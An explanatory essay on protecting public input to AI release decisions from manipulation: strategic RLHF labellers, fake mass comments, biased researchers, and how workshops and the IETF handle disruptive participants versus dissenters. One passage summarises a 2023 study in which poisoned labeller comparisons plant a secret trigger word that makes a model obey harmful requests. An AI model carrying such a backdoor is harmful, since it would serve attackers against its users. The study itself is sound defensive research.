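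The model doesn't describe an ordinary argument well, because people hear reasons as well as numbers and may stop listening to someone tedious. It better describes an exercise in which participants repeatedly see the group's estimates and revise their own. Even there, the organiser can avoid most of the problem by allowing only one or two revisions.

### A researcher who never changes their results

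Holman and Bruner concluded in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* that one permanently biased researcher prevents a community from ever settling on the truth, even when its members collect evidence rather than just average opinions. They added this researcher to a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which researchers choose between two options, such as two medical treatments, without knowing which is better. The researchers share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, update their beliefs and choose again.

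In an invented example, an old drug works for 50% of patients and a new one for 55%. Three honest researchers each try the new drug on 100 patients and report 55 successes, while a biased colleague reports only 30 out of 100. Together they report 195 successes among 400 patients, or about 49%, so the new drug looks slightly worse than the old one. The honest researchers go back to the old drug and stop collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake.

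Holman and Bruner explored two solutions, one of which lets researchers choose whom to trust. In the example, they would have good reason to be suspicious, because if the new drug really works for 55% of patients, the chance of 30 or fewer successes in 100 is less than one in a million. A more careful biased researcher would report 48 successes, which is harder to detect but also does less damage. Choosing whom to trust is also risky, because three researchers who share a faulty method might stop listening to the one colleague who got it right.

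At the release workshop, this researcher could be an employee who always reports that the employer's safeguards worked. Such a person would easily pass a test for courtesy, so having others repeat the safeguard tests independently would be a better defence than a strict chair.

### How people's choices train a chatbot

Public input can also affect an AI model directly. The older training method mentioned earlier, in which people choose between answers, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form it has three steps:

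1. People, known as labellers, see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that get high scores.

The reward model usually assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that stronger preferences make them more consistent. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that someone chooses A is:

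P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, a labeller chooses A about 73% of the time, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3 points.

When labellers disagree, this training has to combine their preferences, so it works as a voting rule even if the developer never chose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research which found that it often resembles the Borda count. With four options, a Borda count gives each voter's favourite 3 points, the next 2, the next 1 and the last 0.

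A Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three labellers rank four responses A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Response A gets 13 points and B gets 12, so A wins. If one of B's supporters pretends to rank them B, C, D, A, then A falls to 11 points and B wins with 12, even though most labellers still prefer A to B.

### What one dishonest labeller could do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked how much damage labellers could do by misreporting their preferences. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can ever get a result they like better by misreporting. They showed that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

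The smallest example has two labellers, two responses and two features, which we can call detail and caution. One labeller cares only about detail and the other only about caution. The method chooses the response with the highest total value.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Amount of caution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to the labeller who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
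| Value to the labeller who wants caution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first pretends to dislike caution | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the method chooses A. If the labeller who wants detail pretends to dislike caution as strongly as they like detail, the method chooses B. The dishonest labeller gains 0.25 and the honest one loses 0.5.

The worst case gets much worse with more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about something that nobody cares about. Suppose nine labellers each care about accuracy with a strength of 1, and the method lets anyone claim a strength of up to 9. Response A is accurate. Response B is useless to the nine, but it contains something a tenth labeller slightly prefers, along with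 many semicolons, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller claims to care about semicolons with a strength of 9, that claim can match or narrowly outweigh the others' combined interest in accuracy, and the method chooses B.

The proof relies on a method that accepts one labeller's report of a preference as strong as all the others' combined. A developer could weaken the attack by limiting how strong a preference any labeller can report. The proof also assumes that the dishonest labeller knows a lot about the other labellers and the available responses, but a paid worker who sees a few hundred response pairs knows little about either.

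The results are theoretical, and the main paper reports no experiments. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested a related attack in which malicious labellers tried to plant a secret word that would make a model obey harmful requests. The attackers needed to corrupt about 5% of the training comparisons for the word to work reliably after training. One honest-looking worker among a thousand would not normally supply that large a share.

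### The cost of preventing it

Under a strategyproof method, no labeller can gain by lying. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* labellers will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value.

The proof builds on a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. If a voting rule doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes, it can be strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their way. Suppose that voter is one of ten labellers. Their favourite response is worth 1 to them and nothing to the rest, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all ten. The strategyproof rule chooses the favourite, with a total value of 1, over the compromise, with a total of 9.9. Adding chance to the rule doesn't remove the worst case. But strategyproof methods lose nothing when everyone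 has the same favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up a little honesty for a better result:

1. Estimate separately how much each labeller values each feature of a response.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate, because nobody's preferences can be known exactly from a limited number of choices.
3. For each feature, take the median across the labellers, and do this for every plausible combination of their values.
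4. Choose the behaviour that does best if the least favourable of these medians is correct.

As with risk estimates, the median limits the effect of exaggeration. A labeller who reports a preference for semicolons with a strength of 9 has no more effect on the median than one who reports a strength of 2. Labellers can still gain slightly by lying, because estimation errors may change which labeller is in the middle. The maximum gain is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Halving that gain therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

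The method's guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is a serious limitation for AI safety. A model that gives more detail about viruses may also give more help to a terrorist, and people disagree about release largely because of such trade-offs.

The median can also neglect a minority. Suppose 90% of labellers give no weight to how a model treats disabled people, and 10% give it a weight of 10. The average weight is 1, but the median is 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median gets closer to the average as the number of labellers grows, but in a case this lopsided the gap remains however many labellers there are. Neglecting such a minority could be a serious loss, because the public's attention to disability was one of the most useful results of Anthropic's 2023 experiment.

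### When exaggeration becomes impossible

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, August 2026) found a special case in which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. It requires labellers who always choose the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

A labeller who prefers A to B by 1 point would, with the usual randomness, choose A in about 73 of 100 similar comparisons. By pretending to prefer it by 3 points, they can raise this to 95 and pull the model further towards A. A perfectly consistent labeller already chooses A every time, so they can't exaggerate. Each comparison is then a plain vote, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. Polis has the same advantage because people can only agree, disagree or pass.

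Labellers get tired, misread things and change their minds. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that with any such randomness, a labeller can always do better by exaggerating more, but that the model's behaviour gets very close to the strategyproof case when labellers are nearly consistent on every question. Exaggeration is therefore most dangerous on questions people find hard to answer.

Rules that prevent exaggeration also prevent people from honestly reporting that something matters a lot to them. Suppose 60 labellers would each gain 1 from response A, and 40 would each gain 10 from response B. Response A is worth 60 in total and B is worth 400. With plain votes, the trained model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average value of 196, compared with 400 if it always gave B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger.

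In tests on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and moral dilemmas involving accidents, the strategyproof method lost only a limited share of the best possible total value. But when the tests used the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot responses, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened under the strategyproof method, RLHF and even the method that maximised total value.

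All these results assume that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the developer knows roughly which questions the model will get after release. A strategyproof rule only gives people a reason to be honest, so a labeller who sincerely wants a model that helps terrorists can still vote for one.

### One person posing as many

The calculations so far apply only if each person takes part once. Suppose nine people honestly put a risk at 10%, and one person opens ten accounts and answers 100% from all of them. The mean rises to 57%. The median jumps to 100% because the fake accounts are now the majority, whereas a single dishonest answer would not have moved it.

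In the best-documented case of this kind in a public consultation, the US Federal Communications Commission asked in 2017 for comments on a plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received over 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

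Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents per comment, according to WBFO (2021). Marketing companies used free gifts to attract people to websites, then took their identities and made up comments in their names. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) reproduces the opening example from the New York attorney general's report, a comment supporting the repeal of net neutrality in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* says that three marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, but that investigators found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud.

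The Daily Beast reports that one 19-year-old college student in California used automated software and made-up identities to submit about 7.7 million comments opposing the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules. His comments were about 35% of the total and nearly twice the number of genuine ones.

The student's fake comments didn't stop the FCC from repealing the rules by three votes to two. US agencies have to consider public comments when they write regulations, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains, but they don't have to do what most of the comments ask. If the FCC had decided by counting comments, the student could have cancelled out most of the industry's campaign by himself. The fake comments probably did more harm by making it harder to find the roughly four million real ones, some of which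 may have contained useful evidence.

Many of the 2017 fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases. AI can now write a different comment for every false name. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which covers health care for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of the total before he told the government and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell such comments from real ones, they did no better than guessing.

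In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase out gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for political campaigns. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written anything. The sample was too small to show how many of the comments were fake, and board members may have had other reasons for their votes.

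AI-written text doesn't prove that a comment is fake. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in recent complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Many of the people who used AI presumably had a real complaint and wanted help with the wording. If an organiser rejected everything that looked AI-written, people who struggle to write formal English would be among the first excluded, while a patient forger could still type fake comments by hand. Identity checks address the actual problem, which is one person taking part many times.

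## How can a disruptive participant be told from a useful dissenter?

Identity checks can stop one person from posing as thousands, but they can't show whether a real person who keeps objecting is helping the group. A dissenter disagrees with the prevailing view and gives reasons, while a disruptive participant repeatedly stops the group from working, whatever their opinion. Felps and his colleagues likewise don't count dissenters as "bad apples" in their model. But one person can be both, and a group that is tired of an argument can easily mistake a dissenter for a disruptive participant.

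### What disagreement does for a group

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that people think more broadly after hearing a minority disagree with them, even if the minority is wrong. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) reports a test of this on 66 students in groups of four. The students heard three lists of 14 words and wrote down the first category they noticed in each. Every list began and ended with fruits, so nearly all the students wrote "fruits". The researchers then gave some students invented feedback about what the others in their group had noticed. Finally, the students heard all 42 words again and wrote down as many as they could remember.

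| Feedback after each of the three lists | Share of words recalled |
|---|---|
| One member noticed birds first | 60% |
| None | 48% |
| Three members noticed birds first | 39% |

Nemeth's explanation is that people who disagree with a majority look at the question from the majority's side, while people who hear a lone dissenter look at it from several sides. The dissenter had to be persistent to improve recall. Feedback after only one list made no reliable difference, and in a second experiment a minority that kept changing its answer didn't help. However, remembering words is very different from judging whether a model is safe, and nobody in these groups argued.

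Persistence alone doesn't persuade people. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a 1974 experiment in which a minority called blue slides green. The minority had no influence when its answers followed no obvious pattern, but it swayed the others in about a fifth of trials when its answers varied with the brightness of the slides. Since the slides were blue in both cases, the experiment shows what makes a dissenter convincing but doesn't help identify which dissenters are right.

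Nemeth also questioned the usual brainstorming rule against criticising ideas. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, she and her colleagues found that telling groups to debate and criticise generally worked better. An organiser who bans criticism to keep a meeting pleasant may therefore lose ideas.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, came closer to a real decision. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. In most groups, each student received only part of the information, and the parts were misleading:

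| | Everything known about the candidate | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| Candidates A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

C was the best candidate but looked like the worst, and the students could discover this only by combining what they knew. All 19 groups whose members had the full information chose C. The researchers sorted the other students into groups according to whom they preferred before the discussion:

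| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups did better if their members disagreed, even when nobody had the right answer. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no information and picked its favourite.

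The middle row is weaker evidence than the last, because with so few groups, a gap between 7% and 26% could just about be due to chance. An earlier experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In it, 12% of groups set up to disagree chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups set up to agree. But by a later count, at most 15 of their 57 groups held the opinions the researchers had tried to give them, so it was a weak test. Both experiments also used problems with a correct answer, whereas a release decision depends partly on values.

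The results still rule out identifying a disruptive participant by whether they are wrong or whether they slow the group down. Dissenters who were wrong also helped their groups. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, but the groups that agreed nearly always chose the wrong pilot.

### How AIDS activists went from protest to committee seats

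In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists deliberately disrupted scientific meetings, and some of them later helped run the research. The sociologist Steven Epstein told their story in two works. In one, *Impure Science* (1996), he admits to strong sympathies for the activists but also reports their mistakes and quarrels.

The activists complained mainly about clinical trials. AZT was the only approved drug against HIV, and for many patients a trial was the only way to get anything else. Researchers wanted "clean" data from patients who were alike and took no other medicines, but people with AIDS often needed several medicines at once. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found three eligible. Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind from an infection, couldn't join a trial for that infection because he had already tried another treatment.

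Strict rules also led patients to cheat. In the first large AZT trial, some participants pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug, and others opened the capsules and tasted the contents to find out whether they had the placebo. Researchers said blood tests revealed little of this. Still, the activists knew things about patients' behavior that the trial designers needed to know.

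At the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, protesters took over the stage before the opening ceremony. ACT UP, the best-known activist group, also handed out a detailed plan for reforming the trials. Susan Ellenberg, a government statistician, told Epstein that she was almost afraid to approach the young men in muscle shirts who had copies. She disagreed with much of the plan, but at several points she thought, "You mean, we're not doing this?" She took it to her colleagues, and soon activists were joining the statisticians' meetings.

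The researchers who ran the trials were less welcoming. They belonged to the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a government-funded network whose committees met in private and chose which drugs to study. One member worried about having a serious scientific discussion with someone who thought an unproven drug was "the greatest thing since sliced bread". In late 1989 ACT UP members crashed one of the group's meetings. Officials offered them an advisory body, which the activists rejected as tokenism. In May 1990 about a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some occupied the office of the network's head, and police arrested 82 people.

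Anthony Fauci, whose institute paid for the trials, then overruled the researchers. He opened all the group's meetings and gave 22 community representatives seats on its committees, including the executive committee. By one account, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric in return.

Many of the activists had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) quotes the virologist Douglas Richman, who said that Harrington's first talk to the group contained errors "that I would have punished a medical student for". Richman later considered him an important contributor, whom the group would have lost if it had judged him by that talk.

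### What the activists changed, and what remained in dispute

The activists helped win broader entry rules, more varied groups of patients and permission for participants to take other medicines. They also supported faster drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to accept changes in the number of certain immune cells as early evidence that a drug worked, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

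Deborah Cotton, who sat on the FDA's advisory committee, voted against approving ddI and a related drug, ddC, on this kind of evidence. She feared that doctors would have many drugs and no way to tell which worked. She also feared that early approval of ddI would prevent its main trial from finishing, but the trial finished and supported the use of cell counts.

A dispute over AZT gives more support to the activists' critics. In 1989 American researchers stopped a trial in infected people without symptoms because those on AZT were developing AIDS more slowly. Martin Hirsch, one of the researchers, thought the data required them to stop, but added that they would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the results. European researchers continued a similar trial until 1993 and found that starting AZT early did not help people live longer. Hirsch's remark doesn't prove that fear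 of protesters affected the decision, but a group that expects to be attacked for one of two answers is not in a good position to choose between them.

The activists changed their own minds as well. Jim Eigo of ACT UP had seen no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could answer an important question quickly. Other activists thought people like him had moved too close to the researchers. Some people also questioned whom the leaders represented, since most were white, middle-class gay men. Michelle Roland, one of the activists, said afterwards, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

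Their inclusion seems to have worked for several reasons. They learned enough science to argue about particular trials, and found allies in statisticians who had been making some of the same criticisms for years. They kept their protests separate from their committee work, and before the NIH demonstration Peter Staley of ACT UP suggested dinner with Fauci to warn him about it. Above all, researchers needed patients to join the trials and follow the rules. AI developers can test and release a model without the help of anyone who might be harmed by it. A member of the public may therefore become as knowledgeable about AI safety as Harrington was about AIDS and still find it harder to get a seat.

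### Can philosophers define harmful dissent?

Some dissent does damage science. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, writing about climate change in 2015, described two ways in which this happens. Researchers waste time answering objections that have no merit, and some avoid a subject or weaken their conclusions because they fear attack. Biddle and Leuschner proposed that dissent from a scientific claim is harmful to the pursuit of knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

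1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks the field's established standards.
3. The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers and accept risks to the public instead.
4. These two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

A producer's risk is that regulators restrict a product that was safe. The public's risk is that they permit one that was dangerous.

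At the release workshop, suppose specialists claim that the model could give serious help to a bioterrorist. A researcher paid by the developer disputes this, citing only the tests in which the model refused to help. This case meets all four conditions. If the specialists are right, people could die if they are ignored. The researcher has broken a basic standard by leaving out the tests in which the model did help, and wants to spare the developer a delay by putting the public at risk.

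The conditions don't cover someone who exaggerates the danger by leaving out the tests in which the model refused. That person is just as careless as someone who understates the danger, but the third condition fails because the mistake favours the public over the producer. Biddle and Leuschner offered the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so they did not claim that all other dissent is harmless. But an organiser who used only these conditions would be stricter with people who understate the danger than with people who exaggerate it.

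Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in several papers and their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that no criteria reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Disputes are often about the standards themselves, and people disagree about which risks are severe or unfair. They also worry that scientists could dismiss legitimate critics by calling their dissent harmful, and that people with doubts would keep quiet to avoid the label. In their view, attacking dissenters also distracts from the reasons the public distrusts scientists.

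The AIDS activists show how hard the criteria are to apply. They rejected an established standard, the clean trial, when lives were at stake. They could have argued that patients themselves would bear the risk of unproven drugs, so the fourth condition was not met. Cotton could have replied that future patients would suffer if nobody found out which drugs worked. Both arguments are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the activists were disruptive.

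This uncertainty is a strong reason not to exclude people for meeting the four conditions, especially when the organiser has an interest in the answer. The conditions are more useful for deciding what to check. If the developer's researcher met all four, the organiser could ask someone independent to repeat the tests and let the researcher stay in the meeting.

### Four hard cases for a rule about conduct

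An alternative is to judge participants only by how they behave. Under this rule, a chair may stop someone for talking past a time limit, shouting over a speaker, insulting people or repeating a point the group has already answered, but never for the conclusion they defend. The chair can test a decision by asking whether they would have stopped someone on the other side for the same behaviour.

A participant who politely reopens a point the group considers settled at every session wouldn't break a rule about manners, but ten minutes in each of six sessions adds up to an hour. A limit on repetition would catch this person, but it could also silence a dissenter of the kind Nemeth found useful, who was effective only when persistent. Much depends on whether the group has answered the point or is just bored with it. If the chair can state the answer in a sentence or two, the person should need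 new evidence, or a flaw in that answer, to raise the point again. If nobody can state the answer, the point was never settled. Rough consensus treats objections the same way.

**A rude person is right.** Epstein reports that in 1990 the writer Larry Kramer, a founder of ACT UP, accused two leading researchers of pumping AZT into patients like geese being fattened for slaughter, and called anyone who said AIDS was manageable a liar. He was right that the drugs of the time could not control the disease, but wrong to doubt that it would become manageable in his lifetime. Combinations of newer drugs made it manageable for many patients from 1996, and he lived until 2020. Kramer wrote this in a magazine, but had he said it at a workshop, the chair could have told him to stop calling people liars and then asked the researchers to answer his claim about the drugs. People who have just been insulted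 don't listen well, so the group is more likely to consider the claim if the chair restates it in neutral words.

In April 2025, Microsoft engineer Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted a talk by Mustafa Suleyman, the company's head of consumer AI, at its 50th anniversary event. She accused Microsoft of supplying AI to the Israeli military for use in Gaza. Suleyman said he heard her protest, she was led out, and Microsoft fired her within days. In September, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The Guardian's investigation probably influenced that decision more than her protest did.

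A conduct rule would let the organiser remove someone who disrupts a talk whether or not she was right, because otherwise anyone with a cause could stop any talk. The same rule would have let AIDS researchers remove the activists who crashed their meeting in 1989, but those activists had no seat and no vote, and the meetings were closed. A ban on interruptions is much easier to defend when people have another way to raise an objection and get an answer, because without one it mainly protects the people already admitted, even if it looks neutral.

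Suppose someone at the release workshop believes that nobody should build more capable models. In the session on whether to release the model, that objection is relevant, and a chair who rules it out has decided the result in advance. In a session on how to score the tests, the same objection is off topic, and the chair can fairly ask the critic to save it for later. But the organiser sets the agenda, and if every session is about how to release the model safely, the objection will be off topic all day, even if the chair applies the same rule to everyone. The organiser therefore needs to schedule time for it.

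The critic may also be useful in the technical session, because someone who hopes to find that a safeguard fails has a reason to look harder than people who hope it works. The critic's motive does not matter as long as they report the results honestly.

### What a screening test would do

An organiser might prefer to screen out disruptive people before a meeting. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a workshop and 20 of them would be disruptive. Suppose also that a screening test, such as a form and an interview, catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and real screening would probably be less accurate, since there is no established test for predicting who will disrupt a meeting.

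| | Disruptive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Fail the test | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Of the 67 people who fail, 49 (about 73%) are harmless. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless applicants are so much more common that the 5% of them who fail outnumber the 90% of disruptive applicants who do.

The test may still be worth using. If the organiser fills 200 places by lottery, an unscreened workshop will have four disruptive participants on average and is almost certain to have at least one. The test lowers that average to about 0.4. It also loses 49 guests, but only about ten of them would have won a place without it. The screened workshop still has a 38% chance of admitting at least one disruptive person, so it needs a capable chair too.

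The test does more harm if it confuses disagreement with disruption. Suppose 100 of the 980 harmless applicants are dissenters, and the test rejects 20 of them along with 29 of the other 880. The total is still 49 and the error rate still 5%, so the organiser would notice nothing unusual. But the test would have rejected a fifth of the dissenters and only about 3% of the others. An interviewer who asks whether applicants "engage constructively" could easily produce this result.

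Evidence of past conduct makes mistakes less common. Suppose the organiser applies the same test only to 100 people who drew complaints at earlier meetings, and 20 of them are disruptive. The test correctly rejects 18 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 4 of the other 80, so only 4 of the 22 people rejected (18%) are harmless. But complaints are reliable only if they describe what a person did. If colleagues complain about people whose opinions annoy them, the group tested will include many dissenters.

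## How can organisers stay open without letting one person derail the work?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has dealt with this problem for decades. It writes many of the technical standards for exchanging data over the internet, and it doesn't choose its participants. Salz writes that anyone with the time and interest is "entitled and urged" to join its working groups. Danyliw (2026) reports in *IETF Chair & IESG Report* that the March 2026 meeting had 1,692 registrations, 23% of them from first-time attendees. The IETF waived the fee for 450 of the 883 people who joined remotely, at a cost of about $122,000.

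### How rough consensus works

The IETF doesn't vote, partly because it has no fixed membership and so can't say who would be entitled to. It uses rough consensus, under which a group must answer objections but doesn't have to satisfy the objector. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The chair asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, rather than whether everybody likes it.
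2. Anyone who objects gives a reason.
3. The group either changes the proposal or explains why the problem isn't serious enough to justify a change.
4. If the objector is still unhappy, the chair decides whether the group has really considered the objection.
5. If it has, the chair declares rough consensus and explains the decision to the objector.
6. The objector can appeal.

At face-to-face meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea, then use the response to decide where to start the discussion. Humming is meant to look less like a vote than a show of hands, but Resnick complains that some chairs still treat the loudest hum as the winner.

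Resnick gives two examples of how little numbers matter to consensus. In the first, a hundred people support a design and five warn that it will clog the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. In the second, a participant wants the group to adopt his own algorithm, and the group explains why it prefers a well-tested one. He then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to write in support of his. The chair asks each of them for new information and receives none, so the group can go ahead with the well-tested algorithm.

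At the release workshop, this rule would protect the virologist better than a majority vote and obstruct the group less than a unanimity requirement. If she says the model's instructions would work, the other 49 participants can't proceed until somebody has addressed her point, but a participant who keeps saying "no" without giving a reason can't stop them.

The rule gives the chair a lot of power, which is why Resnick insists on appeals. It also works only if the group can tell when it has answered an objection. In engineering it often can. But suppose the nurse says that a 1% chance of an outbreak is too high and the developer replies that the benefits are worth it. Whether that reply answers the objection depends on the values in dispute. Bystanders also can't opt out of a dangerous release the way engineers can ignore a bad internet standard. Rough consensus therefore suits the technical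 part of the workshop much better than the question of how much risk to accept.

Resnick also warns chairs about people who drop an objection because they are tired of arguing. The group still has to answer the objection, even if the person who raised it has left, because otherwise the chair will reward whoever can talk longest.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Rough consensus stops a disruptive participant from blocking a decision, but not from sending forty emails a day. For that the IETF has sanctions. Under rules adopted in 2004, the chair of a working group first spoke to the person privately and then gave a public warning. If this failed, the chair could consult the area director, who oversees several groups, and suspend the person from posting to the group's mailing list for up to 30 days. The person could still read the list. These steps come from RFC 3934. (The IETF publishes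 its rules and standards in a numbered series called RFCs.)

RFC 3683 let the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the standards process, propose to revoke someone's posting rights. *Revocation Practice* (Rose, 2004) presents this as a "drastic" measure for when milder ones have failed. The IESG had to cite the offending messages and ask the whole community for comments before it decided.

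In February 2026 the IETF published a replacement for both, Eggert and Lear (2026), in *IETF Community Moderation*.

| | Rules of 2004 | Rules published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The chair, or the IESG in severe cases | The chair, or a team of moderators if the chair doesn't respond or the person disrupts several forums |
| Suspension from a group's list | Up to 30 days | Temporary or indefinite |
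| Suspension across several lists | Only after community-wide comment | Moderators can impose it directly |
| Public notice | Warnings and severe actions are public | Required for suspensions of more than 14 days |
| Return after a long ban | Normally after at least a year | The person may ask after a year, then once a year |
| Appeal | To the area director, the IESG and then the Internet Architecture Board | The same, but nobody can appeal a refusal to lift a ban |

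The new rules also mention milder measures, such as limiting how often someone can post or checking their messages before they appear. The rules cover only online discussion, so chairs still manage in-person meetings.

The 2026 rules take effect only after the moderators write detailed procedures, with input from the community, and the IESG approves them. Until then the 2004 rules remain in force. A June 2026 copy of the IETF's *Active teams* page lists only the old moderators of the general discussion list, which suggests that the new rules were not yet in force, though such pages are often out of date.

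### Complaints that the rules were too weak and too harsh

The IETF rarely used its most severe sanction. *OT* (Homme, 2022), a message to an IETF mailing list, quotes former IETF chair Brian Carpenter, who counted two cases in early 2006 and one in May 2019. The IESG's *Last Call* (2022) began a fourth in September 2022, proposing to suspend one participant from four lists. Four cases in 18 years is very few for an organisation of this size, but the number of severe sanctions is a poor measure of disruption because a difficult procedure discourages people from using it. The number of private warnings and short suspensions would be a better guide, but there seems to be no public total.

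Eggert and Lear think the old system was often too weak. Chairs had to follow a slow procedure that assumed the person causing trouble was misguided and would listen to reason. They could act only on their own list, so if someone caused trouble on five lists, five chairs had to notice. A former area director also found that suspensions didn't change certain people's behaviour, no matter how many there were or how long they lasted.

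The debate over the 2022 case shows how much time a slow procedure can take. Participants argued about whether one person was wasting people's time, and their archived thread contains more than 200 messages. Reading it at a minute per message would take over three hours.

Other complaints were about unfairness. The community had never agreed on what disruption meant, so each chair applied a different standard. In the messages headed *Change of position*, one participant said that giving someone one of the few such bans in IETF history sounded like punishment, whatever the IESG intended. Another replied that letting moderators control the posts of someone with a record of disruption was not punishment unless they also blocked harmless posts. In a further message, a participant pointed out that the IETF had told people its general list was important for full participation, and suggested that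 moderators could approve the person's posts one at a time instead. This seems a good compromise because the group would still get any useful objections, but somebody would have to read every post.

To protect dissenters, the 2026 rules state that nobody is disruptive merely for being outside the rough consensus. The rules apply regardless of someone's role or past technical contributions, which is sensible because Felps and his colleagues expected the most harm from people too senior or too skilled for teammates to control. Moderators may not serve on the IESG or the Internet Architecture Board, which hear appeals.

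Two of the examples of disruption in the new rules are less reassuring. One is repeatedly arguing against a working group's approved charter, the document that sets out its task. If a workshop's charter were "how to release the model safely", a critic who kept saying that nobody should release it would be breaking the rules and would need another forum to challenge the charter. The other example is "sealioning", which means making endless polite requests for evidence to wear others down. A safety researcher who keeps asking for unpublished test results may look the same. A chair could tell them apart by checking whether anyone has ever supplied the evidence.

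### What facilitators do about difficult members

Citizens' assemblies can't borrow these sanctions directly. Members meet for a few weekends, so a 30-day ban would usually mean expulsion, and each member fills a place in a balanced sample. Facilitators therefore try to prevent trouble. They commonly take these steps, in roughly this order:

1. At the first session, they ask members to agree on ground rules, such as letting people finish and criticising ideas instead of people.
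2. They seat members at small tables, each with its own facilitator, and mix the tables between sessions.
3. They go round the table so that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice.
4. If someone keeps breaking the rules, a facilitator talks to them in private during a break.
5. If nothing else works, the organisers ask the person to leave.

Small tables limit how much one person can disrupt, even when the other steps fail. In an assembly of 49 people at seven tables, someone who never stops talking can spoil a session for six others rather than 48. Organisers can also mix the tables between sessions so that the same six people don't sit with that person all weekend.

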